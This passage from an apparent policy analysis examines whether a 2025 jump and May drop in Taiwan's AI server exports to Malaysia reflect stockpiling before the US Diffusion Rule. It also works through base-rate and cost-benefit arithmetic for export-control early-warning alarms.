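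The Federal Reserve data fit this explanation. Taiwan's AI-related exports to countries other than the United States fell by a third between the first and second quarters, while those to the United States rose by 64 percent. But the Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports to most countries, so a rush before its deadline could also have caused a fall across many destinations. If exports to Japan and the other allies exempt from the caps fell as steeply as exports to Malaysia, tariffs would be the more likely cause. Waugh notes that much of the AI trade was exempt from tariffs, which weakens the tariff explanation for servers in particular.

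New data centers explain the growth in Taiwan's exports better than the fall in May. The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China* puts data center investment in Malaysia at over $25 billion in 18 months. Taiwanese and American companies also build servers there. According to TrendForce, Super Micro's new capacity in Johor began shipping in late 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month, so some of Taiwan's exports may have been equipment for these factories. Exports can drop from one month to the next when a large project finishes taking deliveries, but a project with 10,000 H100s needs about $350 million of servers at the prices in the American indictment. Exports fell by $1.6 billion in May, so several large projects would have had to finish taking deliveries at the same time.

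Product launches are a weaker explanation. Nvidia was increasing deliveries of its Blackwell chips in early 2025, and more expensive servers raise the value of trade even if the number shipped stays the same. These changes would explain a rise in many countries followed by further growth, but not a sharp drop in one of them.

Diversion to China may have added to the spring figures. C4ADS cites reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and orders from one buyer that large can move a monthly total. But the H20 requirement of 9 April gave Chinese buyers more reason to use Malaysia, and shipments there fell soon afterwards. Greater scrutiny may have reduced shipments. Malaysia's trade minister said in March that Washington wanted the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for exporting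 these chips on 14 July, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). Diversion and a rush can also overlap, since a smuggler supplied through Malaysia had the same reason as a cloud company to buy before the caps.

Singapore is the most convenient comparison. Average monthly exports to Malaysia fell by $1.36 billion between March–April and May–June, while those to Singapore fell by $0.24 billion, a difference of $1.1 billion. But the Diffusion Rule would have capped Singapore too, so if buyers there had also rushed, this comparison would understate the rush in Malaysia. Exports to Singapore did not peak in April, which suggests that the rush was concentrated among a few buyers with Malaysian sites, such as Oracle, rather than common to every country facing a cap.

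The figures suggest a moderate rush in Malaysia on top of fast growth. They don't support attributing the whole 366 percent to stockpiling, because exports stayed well above their 2024 level even in the two weakest months.

### Why most alarms are false

The Malaysian case attracted attention because the jump was so large. An agency that checks many products and routes every month will find other large jumps by chance, and if rushes are rare, most of its alarms will be false. The share of alarms that are real is

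b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of cases with a rush, d is the chance of detecting one and f is the chance of a false alarm in an ordinary case.

Suppose the agency checks 1,000 cases, of which 10 are rushes. If its test detects 80 percent of rushes and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of ordinary cases, it finds 8 rushes and raises about 50 false alarms. If the agency also requires an alarm from a second, independent record with the same accuracy, it raises only about two or three false alarms but finds only six or seven of the ten rushes.

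| Share of cases with a rush | Alarms that are real, one record | Alarms that are real, two independent records |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% |

A credible leak moves a case down the table, because rushes are more common when buyers know a control is coming. The same jump in shipments is therefore more likely to be a rush in the weeks after a leak than in a random month.

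Independent records are hard to find. A Taiwanese export declaration and the matching Malaysian import declaration can confirm each other's quantities, but the quantities in both will rise if a new data center opens. If the second record gives a false alarm half the time the first one does, adding it raises the share of real alarms in the top row only from 14 to about 20 percent.

Records that measure different things are more useful together. A jump in customs data is much harder to explain as ordinary growth when contracts also show that delivery dates were moved earlier. Epoch AI applied a similar idea in its two smuggling estimates, since every smuggled chip must be both diverted and resold.

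### Early warning and proof after the event

How strong an alarm needs to be depends on what officials would do about it. Acting is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the rush is real, B is the benefit of acting on a real one and C is the cost of acting on a false one. Asking a seller for its delivery schedule costs little. If the benefit is 20 times the cost, officials should ask whenever the chance is above about 5 percent, so even an alarm with a 14 percent chance of being real is worth a call. Bringing forward the date of a rule disrupts many innocent companies. If a mistake costs as much as a correct decision gains, the chance should be above 50 percent.

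Early warning needs records that arrive quickly. Taiwan requires listed companies to publish their monthly sales by the 10th of the next month. Culpium's *Tracking the AI Compute Rollout With Taiwan Monthly Data* calls these figures the best leading indicator of demand. Server makers' sales can therefore trigger a running-sum alarm before Malaysia or China publishes detailed trade figures. The sales figures don't show which country received the servers, so an alarm is mainly a reason to check other records.

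Proving a rush after the event takes longer because the analyst needs to see what buyers did next. For the Diffusion Rule, Taiwanese figures showed the fall in May and June, but judging its size required data through November. Revised statistics, delivery schedules and records of when the chips first ran can strengthen the case, though by then officials can no longer change the control window.

Taiwanese companies must report their November sales by 10 December, so the early-warning figures for the remote-access rule of November 2026 will arrive before the relief for goods en route ends on 19 December. A rush will be harder to prove than it was for the Diffusion Rule, because the new license requirement and Nvidia's halt on server shipments would both reduce deliveries to Malaysia even if nobody had stockpiled.
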